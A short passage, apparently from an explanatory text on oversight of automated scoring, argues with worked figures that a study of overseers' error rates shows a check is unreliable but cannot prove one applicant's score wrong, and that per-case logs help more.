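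Even an excellent study proves little about an individual applicant's score. In the earlier example using the EduPanel experts' rates, overseers missed 112 of 200 errors among 10,000 outputs, so an applicant with a wrong score had a 56 percent chance that nobody would object. But only 112 of the 8,932 outputs they accepted, or 1.3 percent, were wrong. A rejected applicant can therefore cite the study to show that the check is unreliable, but not that her own score was wrong. To show that, she needs her application, the score and an explanation of how the application led to the score, so a log that can reconstruct her case may be more useful to her than the study.
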